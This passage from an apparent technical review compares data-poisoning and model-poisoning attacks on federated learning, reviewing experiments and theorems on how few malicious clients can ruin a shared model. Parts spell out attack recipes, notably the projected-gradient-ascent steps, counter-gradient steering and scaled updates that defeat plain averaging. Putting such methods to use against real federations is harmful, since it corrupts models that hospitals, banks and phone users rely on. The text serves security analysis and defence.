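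Restricting what counts as permitted data shrinks the reachable set. In order of increasing freedom,

$$R_{\text{labels only}} \subseteq R_{\text{valid images}} \subseteq R_{\text{any numbers}} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^d$$

Bouaziz and colleagues tested three attackers. The first could use any real numbers as pixel values, the second only whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an ordinary image file, and the third only images very close to real photographs. The attack became less effective with each restriction. Their main results use the second attacker, whose images must be valid files but need not be recognizable.

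### What the poisoned images did

Bouaziz and colleagues compared three malicious gradients. Gradient ascent reverses the batch's average gradient so that training increases the loss. The orthogonal attack makes the average gradient perpendicular to the honest gradient, so that training should make no progress. *Little Is Enough*, an attack from 2019, shifts each entry of the average honest gradient by a multiple of the spread among honest gradients. It aims to do harm with a gradient still resembling one from a slightly unusual honest participant.

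Each attack was tested in two versions, one where the attacker writes the gradient directly and one where it has to use images. This controlled comparison, which most of the literature lacks, isolates the effect of having to go through data, because both attackers see the same model and act at every step.

The network has ten classes to choose from, so random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy. Some of the results were:

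| Training method | Poisoned share of each batch | Attacker writes the gradient | Attacker supplies images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, plain average | 1% | 10% accuracy with all three attacks | Little Is Enough made 3 of 4 runs diverge; the other two attacks slowed training slightly at most |
| Adam, plain average | 1% | 10% accuracy with all three attacks | 66% accuracy with all three attacks |
| Adam, plain average | 20% | 10% accuracy with all three attacks | 61% to 63% accuracy |
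| SGD, Multi-Krum | 5% | 15% accuracy with Little Is Enough | a drastic loss of accuracy with Little Is Enough |

SGD is the plain gradient step from earlier. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the steps according to the recent size of the gradients. Without an attack, the network reached 67 percent with Adam.

The top row contains the paper's main result, that 1 percent of poisoned points can reduce a neural network to random guessing. This refutes any claim that poisoned data can only slightly lower a neural network's accuracy, and Bouaziz and colleagues believe they were the first to do it with data alone. Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved that data can match gradient attacks, but only for convex models, which exclude neural networks. The collapse required one particular attack against plain SGD, and it did not occur in one of the four runs.

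With Adam, writing the gradient destroys the model at 1 percent, while poisoned images lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even at 20 percent, poisoned images lower accuracy by only about five or six points, although they slow training a lot. The best accuracy came at epoch 4 without an attack and at epoch 34 under gradient ascent.

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam normalises the combined gradient, so training can't diverge as abruptly as it does with SGD. The effect of an attack probably depends largely on the length of the gradient. An attacker who writes a long enough gradient can outweigh 99 honest ones and reverse the total, and Adam will then take normal-sized steps in the wrong direction. Poisoned images that can't reverse the total can only make it noisier. With SGD, they can also cause one oversized step that moves the weights to a bad point, where the next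 gradients may be even larger.

With 5 percent of images poisoned, Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10 percent of malicious inputs, accepted almost none of the poisoned images made for gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack, but 91 percent of those made for Little Is Enough. So poisoned images can evade detection when the gradient they imitate does. Accepted images did not always do damage, though. With 1 percent poisoned, Multi-Krum accepted 92 percent of the Little Is Enough images, but Bouaziz and colleagues caution that a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

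Bouaziz and colleagues also trained small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with Adam. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack caused a collapse once the poisoned share was high enough, while Little Is Enough only slowed training. This reverses the ranking from the other network, so the best gradient to imitate seems to depend heavily on the model. They note that gradient inversion was too slow for them to try larger models and datasets.

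A server could limit the harm by keeping the best version of the model so far. The paper reports that stopping training early helps against the attack, as one would expect if the damage comes as a sudden collapse. Going back to an old version is only a partial remedy for a model that must keep learning.

### Changing nothing but the labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study a more restricted attacker, who sees the model and the gradients at every step but can only change some of the labels on existing examples.

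With the images fixed, the attacker can calculate the best labels directly. Let $h_j$ be the part of the honest gradient that belongs to class $j$. Changing an example's label from its true class $y$ to class $c$ reduces the agreement between the poisoned gradient and the honest one in proportion to

$$h_c \cdot x - h_y \cdot x$$

For each example, the attacker finds the class $c$ that makes this quantity largest. It then ranks the examples by that largest value and flips the labels of as many top-ranked examples as its budget allows. For softmax regression and a plain average, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice of flips opposes the honest gradient more in that step. The proof doesn't cover the damage over a whole training run, because the most harmful flips in one step may not be the best ones for causing harm in later steps.

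In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, these label flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. A fixed number of flips usually did more damage when spread over a larger pool of examples, because a larger pool contains more examples worth flipping. A data poisoner would therefore often do better to spread wrong labels across many phones than to concentrate them on a few.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi make the surprising claim that label flipping did almost as much damage as the Little Is Enough attack when the server used a trimmed mean or a median instead of the average. They suggest that gradients from genuine images with valid labels stay close enough to honest gradients to get through the filtering. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the label flipper in a few ways.

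They matched the share of flipped labels to the share of malicious clients in the gradient attack. But an attacker who flips 10 percent of all labels might control 10 percent of the data and flip every label, or control 40 percent and flip a quarter of them. In the second case, the label flipper has four times as many clients as the gradient attacker. The gradient attack also used a fixed shift of three standard deviations, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues tuned the shift to do the most harm. Finally, the trimmed mean removed only the top and bottom 10 percent of values, too few for tests in which the corrupted share reached 45 percent. The results show that well-chosen labels can do serious harm under these rules, but they don't establish that a label flipper can do nearly as much harm as a model poisoner with the same clients.

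### From one gradient to a federated update

In the journal version of the inversion paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) report the same experiments but call their threat model "impractical" for now. They list four assumptions that future work should relax: the attacker has spare data similar to the training data, knows the current weights, may submit images that no human would accept, and can make new images at every step.

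Very few phones fit this description, because most owners can't see the model and the server rarely selects any one phone. Even if an owner can read the model, the phone would have to receive it, run a slow search for poisoned images, and train on them before the round ends.

A hospital or bank is a better fit if a data manager there can read the model and edit the records. In a federation of a hundred equally weighted institutions, that person controls 1 percent of every round, the share at which three of the four runs diverged. Institutions usually have spare time and computing power. But their staff might notice that the new X-rays look like static, so limits on the images' appearance would probably restrict the attack more than they did in the experiments. A hospital's patients may also differ from everyone else's, which would make its spare data less useful for estimating the honest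 gradient.

Local training also makes it harder to produce a chosen update with poisoned data. The experiments combine the gradients after every step, so each poisoned image has to produce the right gradient for only one known model. In federated averaging, the client takes many steps before it sends anything. The images may produce the desired gradient at the first step, but that step changes the local model, so the same images produce a different gradient at the next one. With the FEMNIST settings, even a client with 20 images takes ten steps and uses each image five times, each time on a different version of the model. The attacker has to choose pixels so that all ten gradients add up to the update it wants. If the program shuffles the batches in an order the attacker can't predict, the attacker must also find images that work for most orders.

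An attacker could ignore this problem if the local model barely moves. In the logistic-regression example, ten steps bring $p$ from 0.99 to 0.97, so the gradient hardly changes and a calculation for one step would be almost right for all ten. After 1,000 steps, $p$ is about 0.01 and the gradient has almost vanished. The attacker can therefore predict the short update from a small dataset fairly easily, but a large dataset gives a longer update that is much harder to aim.

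The attacker could instead account for every local step when choosing the pixels. Geiping and colleagues describe this as intractable for the full training of a deep network. They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that accounts for only the next two steps but across 24 networks at once, takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training. Ten steps on 20 images is a far smaller problem, and a patient attacker with a small model could probably solve it. A thousand steps on 2,000 images looks much less feasible.

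Geiping and colleagues' attack suggests that poisoned data may not always need to match a gradient precisely. They matched the gradient for one trained network, then trained new networks from scratch on the poisoned images, and the attack still worked. But they needed only a rough direction, and only to change the answer for one image. Ruining the whole model is harder, and the SGD collapse in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments relied on fresh poison at every step. Their framework includes federated averaging, but they didn't test it, so it is still unknown how much of the collapse would survive five epochs of local training.

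## What theory proves about the gap

Three theorems compare the two attackers in the worst case. Their results differ but are compatible, because they measure different kinds of harm and assume different server defences. In the 2022 theorem, data poisoning is equivalent to model poisoning. The 2024 theorem provides the same guarantee against both, and the 2026 theorem shows that model poisoning is strictly more harmful.

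### Steering the shared model with data alone

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues studied *personalized* federated learning, where each client keeps a model of its own and also helps to train the shared one. Client $k$'s own model $w_k$ has to fit the client's data while staying close to the global model $\theta$. Training minimises

$$\sum_k \left[ L_k(w_k; D_k) + \lambda \lVert \theta - w_k \rVert^2 \right]$$

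where $L_k$ is the client's loss and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the two models attract each other. In each round, the client updates $w_k$ and sends the gradient of the penalty, $2\lambda(\theta - w_k)$. The server adds up these gradients and takes a step, which moves $\theta$ towards the clients' models. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the personal models merge with the global one and the system becomes ordinary federated learning.

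The attacker wants the global model to reach a target $X$. In a gradient attack, it can send any vectors it likes, and the attack *converges* if those vectors approach a fixed vector. The theorem assumes a constant learning rate, convex losses (bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum) and a property called *local PAC\* learning*. A system has this property if any client that labels enough examples according to a preferred model will, with probability close to 1, get a personal model as close to the preferred one as it likes, whatever data the other clients hold. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property.

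Under these assumptions, a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to $X$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the attacker has some dataset that brings the model within $\varepsilon$ of $X$.

The proof goes through the model attack, in which the attacker fixes its own model at some $u$ and otherwise follows the protocol. Suppose a gradient attack brings the global model to $X$ while its vectors converge to $g$. The attacker chooses $u$ so that the ordinary protocol would send the same $g$ when the global model is at $X$:

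$$2\lambda (X - u) = g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = X - \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

The honest clients' gradients cancel $g$ at $X$, so $X$ is a resting point under the model attack too. With convex losses, a resting point is a minimum, so training ends there. To turn this into data poisoning, the attacker labels many random examples with $u$'s predictions. Local PAC\* learning then brings the attacker's personal model close to $u$, which brings the global model close to $X$. Conversely, a gradient attacker can reproduce any data poisoning attack by sending the gradients that honest training on the poisoned dataset would produce.

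Suppose each model is a single number, and ten honest clients have plenty of data that fit the value 0. The global model settles at the average of the clients' own models, so an attacker who wants the global model to be 1 needs its own model to be 11. A model poisoner can report 11 directly. A data poisoner can also reach 11 by labeling its examples as a model of 11 would and then training honestly. This is the same scaling trick as in federated averaging, except that the attacker scales its model through its training data.

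If the penalty is the plain distance $\lambda \lVert \theta - w_k \rVert$ instead of its square, no client can pull on the global model with force greater than $\lambda$, however extreme its model is. The ten honest clients then outweigh the attacker. The equivalence still holds, so both attackers are equally limited.

### From a gradient attack to 2,000 images

To use the recipe, the attacker needs to know $g$, which depends on the honest clients' data. Farhadkhani and colleagues find it with a *counter-gradient attack*. The attacker compares the last two global models and subtracts its own contribution to get the sum of the other clients' gradients. It then sends the vector that would bring the global model closest to $X$ if the other clients sent the same gradients again. The attacker needs only the learning rates and the successive global models. The global model provably converges to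 $X$ with the squared penalty, smooth convex losses and a small enough learning rate.

The test of the attack used MNIST and ten honest clients, each holding 6,000 images. The target model labeled every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance but failed when it was the plain distance.

For the data-only version, they made random images that the model $u$ found about equally likely to be any digit, then drew each label according to $u$'s probabilities. Such images lie close to the boundaries between the classes, so their labels carry a lot of information about where the boundaries should be. Training on 2,000 of them made the global model predict the shifted labels. The ten honest clients had 60,000 images in total, so the attacker used 3.3 percent as many as all of them together and a third as many as each one.

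This is impressive, but the attacker was one of eleven clients, or 9 percent of the federation. The attacker's images also contained pixel values outside the range of a real image file. A version of the attack with valid pixel values worked equally well but needed significantly more images.

In linear regression, one poisoned example is enough. But with $N$ clients, the size of its features grows in proportion to $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic outlier check would probably catch it. The attacker can use ordinary-sized examples instead, but needs a number of them proportional to $N^2$. Ignoring the constant, that is about 100 examples for ten clients and a million for 1,000. A million is ten times the most Shejwalkar and colleagues think a phone could handle.

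### How much of this holds in a deployed federation

The theory assumes convexity, which excludes most modern models. In a deep network, swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no single preferred model can be recovered from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still covers a network whose layers are all fixed except the last, and they report a successful gradient attack on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. To do the same with data, the attacker would have to create images that the fixed layers turn into chosen vectors. Gradient inversion attacks have shown that poisoned data can also wreck a network in which every layer is trained, but they often do less damage than writing the gradient directly, so data and gradient attacks are not fully equivalent there.

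The guarantee that enough data will recover any preferred model is also strong. It holds partly because the client's loss is a sum over its examples, so more data eventually outweigh the pull of the global model. If the loss were an average, a thousand copies of a dataset would have no more effect than one. In ordinary federated averaging, the client doesn't keep its own model. It restarts from $\theta_t$ each round and trains for a few epochs, which may not bring it close to 11.

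The theorem also puts no limit on how much data the attacker needs. If a server lets each client train on at most 200 examples, the proof no longer applies, but the attack may still work, since the MNIST experiment shows that a small number of carefully chosen examples can have a large effect.

The requirement that the attack converges is less restrictive than it sounds, because an attacker with a definite target eventually has no reason to keep changing its vector. Once the vector is constant, the ability to adapt gives the attacker no advantage. But the theorem is about where training settles, so it doesn't cover a model poisoner who waits until the last round and replaces the global model in one step, or one who only wants to stop training from settling.

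Finally, the theory assumes that every client takes part in every round, which is roughly true of a federation of banks. In a federation of phones, the server may select a given phone once or never. If it selects an attacker's phone once, the poisoned data have one round to act before honest clients start to undo the effect. A model poisoner can concentrate the whole attack in that round, so occasional participation probably hurts the data poisoner more.

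Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem shows that some data poisoners can match the harm of a gradient attack, which is a good reason to take data poisoning seriously. They also conclude that gradient attacks are "not unrealistic", contrary to Shejwalkar and colleagues. This seems too strong, because a phone's code is still just as hard to take over.

Their impossibility result applies to every algorithm. Suppose $F$ of $N$ clients are malicious, and measure the error as the distance between the global model and the average of the honest clients' preferred models. No algorithm can guarantee an error below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, this limit is about 11 percent of that distance. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error. Attackers can cause this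 much error without sending strange updates, because they can hold the same kind of data as an honest client with unusual preferences.

### The same training loss under both attacks

The 2022 equivalence concerns a server that adds up every update it receives. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) consider servers that filter updates. They ask whether a defence built against model poisoning is stronger than necessary when the threat is only data poisoning.

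In their setting, $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, with $f$ below $n/2$, and each honest client computes one gradient per round from a fresh example. The honest clients' data may differ. $\zeta^2$ is a limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. Write $Q$ for the honest clients' average loss and $Q^*$ for its minimum. The loss must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

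$$\lVert \nabla Q(\theta) \rVert^2 \ge 2\mu \, (Q(\theta) - Q^*)$$

which means that the gradient can only be small where the loss is close to its minimum. Some non-convex losses satisfy this, but deep networks in general come with no such guarantee.

They prove that no algorithm of this type can guarantee an excess loss $Q(\theta) - Q^*$ below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

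when the malicious clients can only poison their data. They also prove that a trimmed mean achieves the same order against model poisoners, if clients send running averages of their gradients (*momentum*) and $f$ stays a fixed proportion away from $n/2$.

The lower bound comes from a situation in which the server can't tell who is lying. Suppose each of ten hospitals has data that can be summarized by one number, and the best model is the average over the honest hospitals. Eight hospitals have the number 0 and two have the number 8. If the two with 8 are malicious, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are malicious, the honest numbers are six 0s and two 8s, so the right answer is 2. The server receives the same messages in both cases. Its safest answer is 1, which is wrong by 1 either way. All ten hospitals follow the training procedure on their data, so the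 server can't identify the attackers from how they train.

The two attackers are equally powerful here because a good filter removes most of the updates that only a model poisoner could send. The updates that pass the filter look like those of an honest but unusual client, and a data poisoner can already produce such updates.

"Equal" here means equal up to a constant factor. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the proofs show that the worst-case excess loss is at least $0.028\,\zeta^2/\mu$ under data poisoning and at most $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$ under model poisoning, which differ by a factor of about 140. The real gap is probably much smaller, because researchers rarely try to tighten the constants in proofs of this kind. But the theorem doesn't rule out a model poisoner doing ten times as much damage as a data poisoner.

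Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider poison scattered across everyone's data. If $b$ of the $m$ examples at every client are corrupt, in addition to the $f$ fully malicious clients, the unavoidable error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu} \left( \frac{f}{n} \, \zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m} \, \sigma^2 \right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variation between examples at a single client. So if clients differ from one another more than the examples within each client do, an attacker does more harm by taking over a tenth of the clients than by corrupting a tenth of everybody's data. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's label flipper usually did better with a larger pool instead, because it had more labels to choose from. In the 2024 analysis, the attacker can make the corrupt examples whatever it wants, and each honest client trims outlying gradients before sending anything.

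All of this concerns untargeted attacks, so it leaves open how the two attackers compare at planting backdoors.

### A gap on data the model has not seen

A model can have a low training loss and still do badly on new examples. Its *generalization error* is its loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this error between the attackers.

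They measure *uniform stability*, the sensitivity of the result to a single training example. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two versions of the honest clients' data that differ in one example, and let $\theta(S)$ and $\theta(S')$ be the final global models. Training is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair,

$$\sup_z \, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta(S); z) - \ell(\theta(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

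Changing one honest example raises the expected loss on any example $z$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the generalization error is also at most $\varepsilon$.

The analysis assumes that the server uses SMEA, a rule that averages the $n - f$ gradients that agree best with one another, meaning those whose covariance matrix has the smallest maximum eigenvalue. (For single numbers, this eigenvalue is the variance.) Implemented exactly, the rule compares every possible subset of that size, about $10^{28}$ of them when 40 of 100 clients are malicious, so it is more useful for theory than for running a large federation. The analysis also assumes that the losses are convex and that no example can produce a gradient longer than some limit $C$.

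With these assumptions, data poisoning adds instability of order $f/(n-f)$. Model poisoning adds at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once $f$ reaches a third of $n$. For 100 clients, the formulas give:

| Malicious clients | Data poisoning, $f/(n-f)$ | Model poisoning, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 | 5.2 |

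The table mainly shows how the gap widens as malicious clients approach half of the federation. Both expressions leave out constants, so the ratio of 2.1 for 40 malicious clients doesn't mean that a model poisoner does 2.1 times as much damage.

In the proof, the model poisoner has two advantages. One is that it can send values larger than any data could produce. Suppose there are 40 malicious clients, which all send $2.06C$, and 60 honest clients, of which 30 send $+C$ and 30 send $-C$. SMEA keeps the 60 values with the smallest variance, which are those from the 40 malicious clients and 20 of the honest clients that sent $+C$. It discards every $-C$. The average is $1.7C$, although no client training honestly on any data could have sent more than $C$.

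The malicious clients' other advantage is that they can adapt during training. Suppose one example at an honest client changes, so that the client's average falls slightly below $C$. The malicious clients see this and switch to sending an enormous number. SMEA now excludes them, the honest values nearly cancel, and the model barely moves. Without the changed example, the model would have moved steadily by $1.7C$ times the learning rate in each round. The data poisoner in this comparison can't react to such a change because it must choose its dataset before training starts.

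The comparison changes the attacker's timing as well as its write access, but the timing may not matter much for the main result. If the data poisoners could swap datasets during training, each of their gradients would still have length at most $C$. Putting that limit into Boudou and colleagues' proof for convex losses roughly doubles the data-poisoning term and leaves its order unchanged. The model poisoners' ability to send values of any size therefore seems to matter more than the timing. If so, a server that capped the length of every client's gradient at $C$ would remove most of the proven gap. Boudou and colleagues suggest capping the length of the server's combined gradient.

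### Below a third

The separation between data poisoning and model poisoning is unproven when the attacker controls less than a third of the clients, and almost every realistic attacker of a phone federation controls far less than that. For $f$ below $n/3$, Boudou and colleagues give an upper bound for model poisoning of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$, but their lower bound is only of order $f/(n-2f)$, which is within a constant factor of the data-poisoning result. They conjecture that the lower bound is tight for SMEA with full gradients, in which case the gap for these values of $f$ is at most a constant factor.

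The example shows why. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the honest clients split into 45 at $+C$ and 45 at $-C$. SMEA has to keep 90 values. Even if it keeps all 10 malicious ones, at least 35 of the other 80 must come from the $-C$ side. The attackers can no longer get one side discarded completely, and if their own values are too extreme, SMEA discards those instead.

In small numerical experiments, Boudou and colleagues did find a gap here. They simulated 15 clients with one example each, training a single-parameter model for five steps, and varied the number of malicious clients from 1 to 7. Under the worst-case data poisoning, the generalization error closely matched the theoretical bound. Their tailored model-poisoning attack produced a substantially higher error throughout, including with fewer than 5 malicious clients. These results check the algebra in the setting the proof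 was built around, but they don't show how large the gap would be for an image classifier on a thousand phones.

The stability bounds allow any number of examples per client, but the proof that model poisoning causes a larger generalization error than data poisoning uses clients with only one example each. The analysis also assumes that each client takes one gradient step per round. Boudou and colleagues expect that several local steps wouldn't change the conclusion, but they haven't proved it.

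In small cross-silo federations, however, one or two dishonest clients can make up a large share of the total. One dishonest bank in a federation of three makes up a third of the clients, and two in a federation of five make up 40 percent.

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

The loss on new data is the training loss plus the generalization error. The 2024 theorem bounds the training loss and the 2026 theorem bounds the generalization error, so both can hold for the same federation. To reduce the training loss, the server needs a roughly correct direction at each step, and the hospital example shows that data poisoning alone can hide that direction as well as any attack can. Stability depends on how much the results of two nearly identical training runs can differ. Here the server benefits because a data poisoner's gradients still come from a well-behaved loss function.

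In the 2024 setting, honest clients also draw fresh examples at every step, so the model has no fixed training set to overfit. Boudou and colleagues fix the training sets in advance, which is closer to the situation of a hospital with a finite archive. They report that earlier experiments consistently found worse test accuracy under model poisoning, and offer their theorem as an explanation. The theorem may explain part of this result, but it doesn't establish such an explanation when attackers control less than a third of the clients, as most of the model poisoners worth worrying about do.

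The 2022 result addresses yet another situation, in which the server doesn't filter, and describes where an attacker can steer the global model. None of the three theorems applies directly to federated averaging of a deep network with several epochs of local training.

### When the attacker can change only labels

A data poisoner who can change only the labels is weaker still, and the plain average can be the best defence against this attacker. Peng, Li and colleagues prove this for federations whose clients hold very different data (*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning*, 2024).

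Peng and colleagues start from the limited size of the gradients. In softmax regression, a false label changes only the term $T_j$ in the gradient $(p_j - T_j)x$, and $T_j$ can only switch between 0 and 1. So the poisoned gradient can differ from the honest average by at most some amount $A$, which depends on the size of the images. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average, and let $\delta$ be the fraction of poisoned clients. Error here means the average squared length of the honest gradient during training, which would shrink towards zero if training went well. With the plain average, an error of order $\delta^2 A^2$ remains however long training lasts. No algorithm that treats clients alike can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$.

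If each client holds only one class, $A$ and $\xi$ are about the same size, and the plain average matches the best possible order. The trimmed mean has an error of order

$$\frac{\delta^2 \xi^2}{(1 - 2\delta)^2}$$

which is 1.6 times $\delta^2\xi^2$ when a tenth of the clients are poisoned, and 25 times when 40 percent are (again ignoring constants).

Trimming fails in the extreme case where each client holds only one class of data. Suppose ten clients each hold images of a different digit. Only the client with the 7s pushes the weights for 7 up, while the others push them down. Its values for those weights are the most extreme, so a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest value discards the only updates that could teach the model to recognize a 7.

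Peng and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held a single class, every method lost accuracy, but the plain average lost the least, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. When the data were spread evenly, the plain average did clearly worse than the filters on softmax regression, while nearly all the methods came close to the accuracy of attack-free training on neural networks. So the claim in the paper's title holds only for very uneven data.

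This is consistent with the 2024 theorem that a trimmed mean is optimal against data poisoning. That theorem assumes the attacker can choose any data, and "optimal" there means optimal up to constant factors. When few clients are poisoned, Peng and colleagues' bound for the trimmed mean also has the best possible order.

The proof for softmax regression relies on pixel values being bounded, so it might extend to attackers who can also edit pixels within the valid range. It can't extend to model poisoners, who can send vectors of any size. A server training on ten hospitals' very different records may do best to average their updates without filtering if the hospitals can only mislabel records, but unfiltered averaging lets a hospital that can edit its training code choose the model.

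## How much accuracy each attacker can destroy

None of the theorems gives the size of the gap for a deep network trained by ordinary federated averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured it in simulation, running untargeted attacks of both kinds on the same federations. If the server uses a plain average, one update from a model poisoner can ruin the model, while a data poisoner usually lowers its accuracy by a few percentage points. If the server limits the length of updates, both attackers do little harm unless they control an implausibly large share of the clients. The paper's headline numbers greatly understate the result for plain averaging.

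### Three simulated phone federations

The main experiments use three datasets. Each client holds an uneven mixture of classes, as a real phone would.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 62 handwritten letters and digits | 10 kinds of photograph | 100 classes of shopping record |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Training examples per client | about 20 | 50 | about 37 |
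| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Local epochs | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 82.4% | 86.6% | 81.2% |

Both attackers have the same aim in each round, which is to move the server's result as far as possible from the honest average. Write $u$ for the average of the honest updates the attacker can compute, and $\text{Agg}(v)$ for the server's result when every malicious client sends $v$. The attacker wants to maximise

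$$\lVert u - \text{Agg}(v) \rVert$$

The model poisoner can choose any $v$, while the data poisoner can send only what honest training on some dataset $D'$ produces.

The data poisoner looks for a good $D'$ by flipping labels. In *static* flipping, class $y$ out of $C$ classes becomes class $C - 1 - y$, so in CIFAR-10 every bird (class 2) becomes a horse (class 7). *Dynamic* flipping gives each example the label that a substitute model rates least likely. It does less damage if the attacker guesses the wrong network design. Neither method was better on every dataset, so Shejwalkar and colleagues tried both and, where appropriate, reported the better one. A real attacker who acts once, without seeing the model, couldn't compare the results before choosing.

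Their model-poisoning attack, *projected gradient ascent*, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains honestly on the compromised clients' clean data and records the average length $r$ of the resulting updates.
2. It starts again from the current global model and trains with the gradient's sign reversed, so that the loss rises. The change in the model is the raw poisoned update.
3. It rescales this update to length $r$.
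4. It multiplies the update by a series of factors, starting from 1. For each factor, it simulates the server's aggregation rule and measures how far the result lands from the honest average.
5. It sends the version that lands furthest away.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on the server's rule. Against norm bounding, the attacker is assumed to know the limit and sends an update of exactly that length. Against Multi-Krum, it uses the largest scaling factor at which the server still selects all the malicious updates. A plain average has no check, so the attacker multiplies its update by something like $10^{20}$.

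Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran three older model-poisoning attacks: Little Is Enough, *STAT-OPT* and *DYN-OPT*. *STAT-OPT* pushes every parameter in the opposite direction to the honest average, and *DYN-OPT* adds to the honest average the largest malicious shift that the server will accept.

The data poisoner acts once, without seeing the model, while the model poisoner sees the model and keeps adapting. The experiments therefore measure how much write access, read access and timing together help the attacker.

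### Two sets of results for the plain average

With a plain average, and each attacker at the ceiling that the authors consider practical, the losses in percentage points were:

| Results | Accuracy without an attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, from the introduction | 83.4% | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| FEMNIST, from the results section | 82.3% | about 5 | about 2 |
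| CIFAR-10, from the introduction | 86.6% | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Purchase, from the introduction | 85.4% | 0.1 | 9.0 |

The two FEMNIST rows contradict each other. In the first, the model poisoner does five times as much damage as the data poisoner, with a tenth of the clients. In the second, the data poisoner does two and a half times as much damage as the model poisoner.

The model poisoner does more damage per client in both rows. On FEMNIST, 0.1 percent is 34 clients and 0.01 percent is about three. Per client, the model poisoner does 50 times as much damage as the data poisoner in the first row and 4 times as much in the second. This is a crude measure, since damage isn't strictly proportional to the number of clients.

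Shejwalkar and colleagues kept both sets of numbers in the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and didn't explain the difference. Shejwalkar's 2023 dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, repeats the second set in the chapter based on the paper, but much of that chapter matches the paper word for word, so the repetition adds little evidence.

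The accuracies without an attack suggest that the two sets come from different runs. The paper's appendix gives 82.4 percent for FEMNIST and 81.2 percent for Purchase, while the introduction gives 83.4 and 85.4 percent. The appendix's FEMNIST figure nearly matches the one in the results section, which slightly favours the results section.

The dataset-size experiment suggests the opposite, at least for data poisoning. Like the results section, it includes tests where each malicious FEMNIST client trains on 20,000 images. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the losses in this experiment as negligible even with 1 percent of clients compromised. A loss of 5 points with only 0.1 percent compromised doesn't fit that description, and a loss of 2 points fits it better but still not well.

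So the damage from data poisoning on FEMNIST was probably somewhere between 2 and 5 points. The model-poisoning numbers have a bigger problem.

### Accuracy in the best round

Shejwalkar and colleagues define an attack's impact as

$$\max_t a_t - \max_t \hat{a}_t$$

where $a_t$ is the accuracy after round $t$ without the attack and $\hat{a}_t$ is the accuracy with it. Each run therefore counts only its best round. If an attacked FEMNIST model reaches 80 percent in round 400 and then collapses to random guessing for the last 100 rounds, the measured loss is 2.4 points.

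According to the paper, under a plain average, the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one model poisoner. The best accuracy is therefore probably close to what the model had reached before that round.

With 0.01 percent of clients compromised, 50 clients per round and 500 rounds, the server should select a malicious client about

$$50 \times 500 \times 0.0001 = 2.5$$

times. The chance that it never does is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8 percent. So in about 92 percent of such runs, the FEMNIST model would end up ruined, however small the reported loss.

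The size of the reported loss would then depend largely on luck. The first malicious selection comes in round 200 on average, but there is a 22 percent chance that it comes within the first 50 rounds, and another 22 percent chance that it comes after round 300 or never. Two runs of the same experiment could easily produce losses of 2 and 10 points. This might explain the discrepancy for model poisoning. It explains the discrepancy for data poisoning less well, because the server selects data poisoners about 25 times in a run and no single selection is decisive. The description of the set-up doesn't include the number of runs averaged for each result.

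The paper presents these results as contradicting earlier claims that a single compromised client can prevent a plain average from converging. But as the paper itself describes the attack, those claims are right about any federation that selects the client even once. Random client selection protects against data poisoning because honest clients can repair the damage between the rounds that include the compromised client, but it can only delay an attack that permanently stops the model from learning.

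It would also delay the attack less in a large production system. With 5,000 clients per round instead of 50, and the same 0.01 percent compromised, a malicious client would first be selected after two or three rounds on average. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that larger rounds made model poisoning more damaging under a plain average, but had no noticeable effect on the other attacks.

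There is a reasonable case for counting the best round, because a server that tests every new model can keep the best one and never send users the ruined version. The server could also easily spot an update multiplied by $10^{20}$ and would lose almost nothing by discarding it. But a server that discards extremely long updates is no longer using an unprotected plain average.

Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over the last tenth of training instead:

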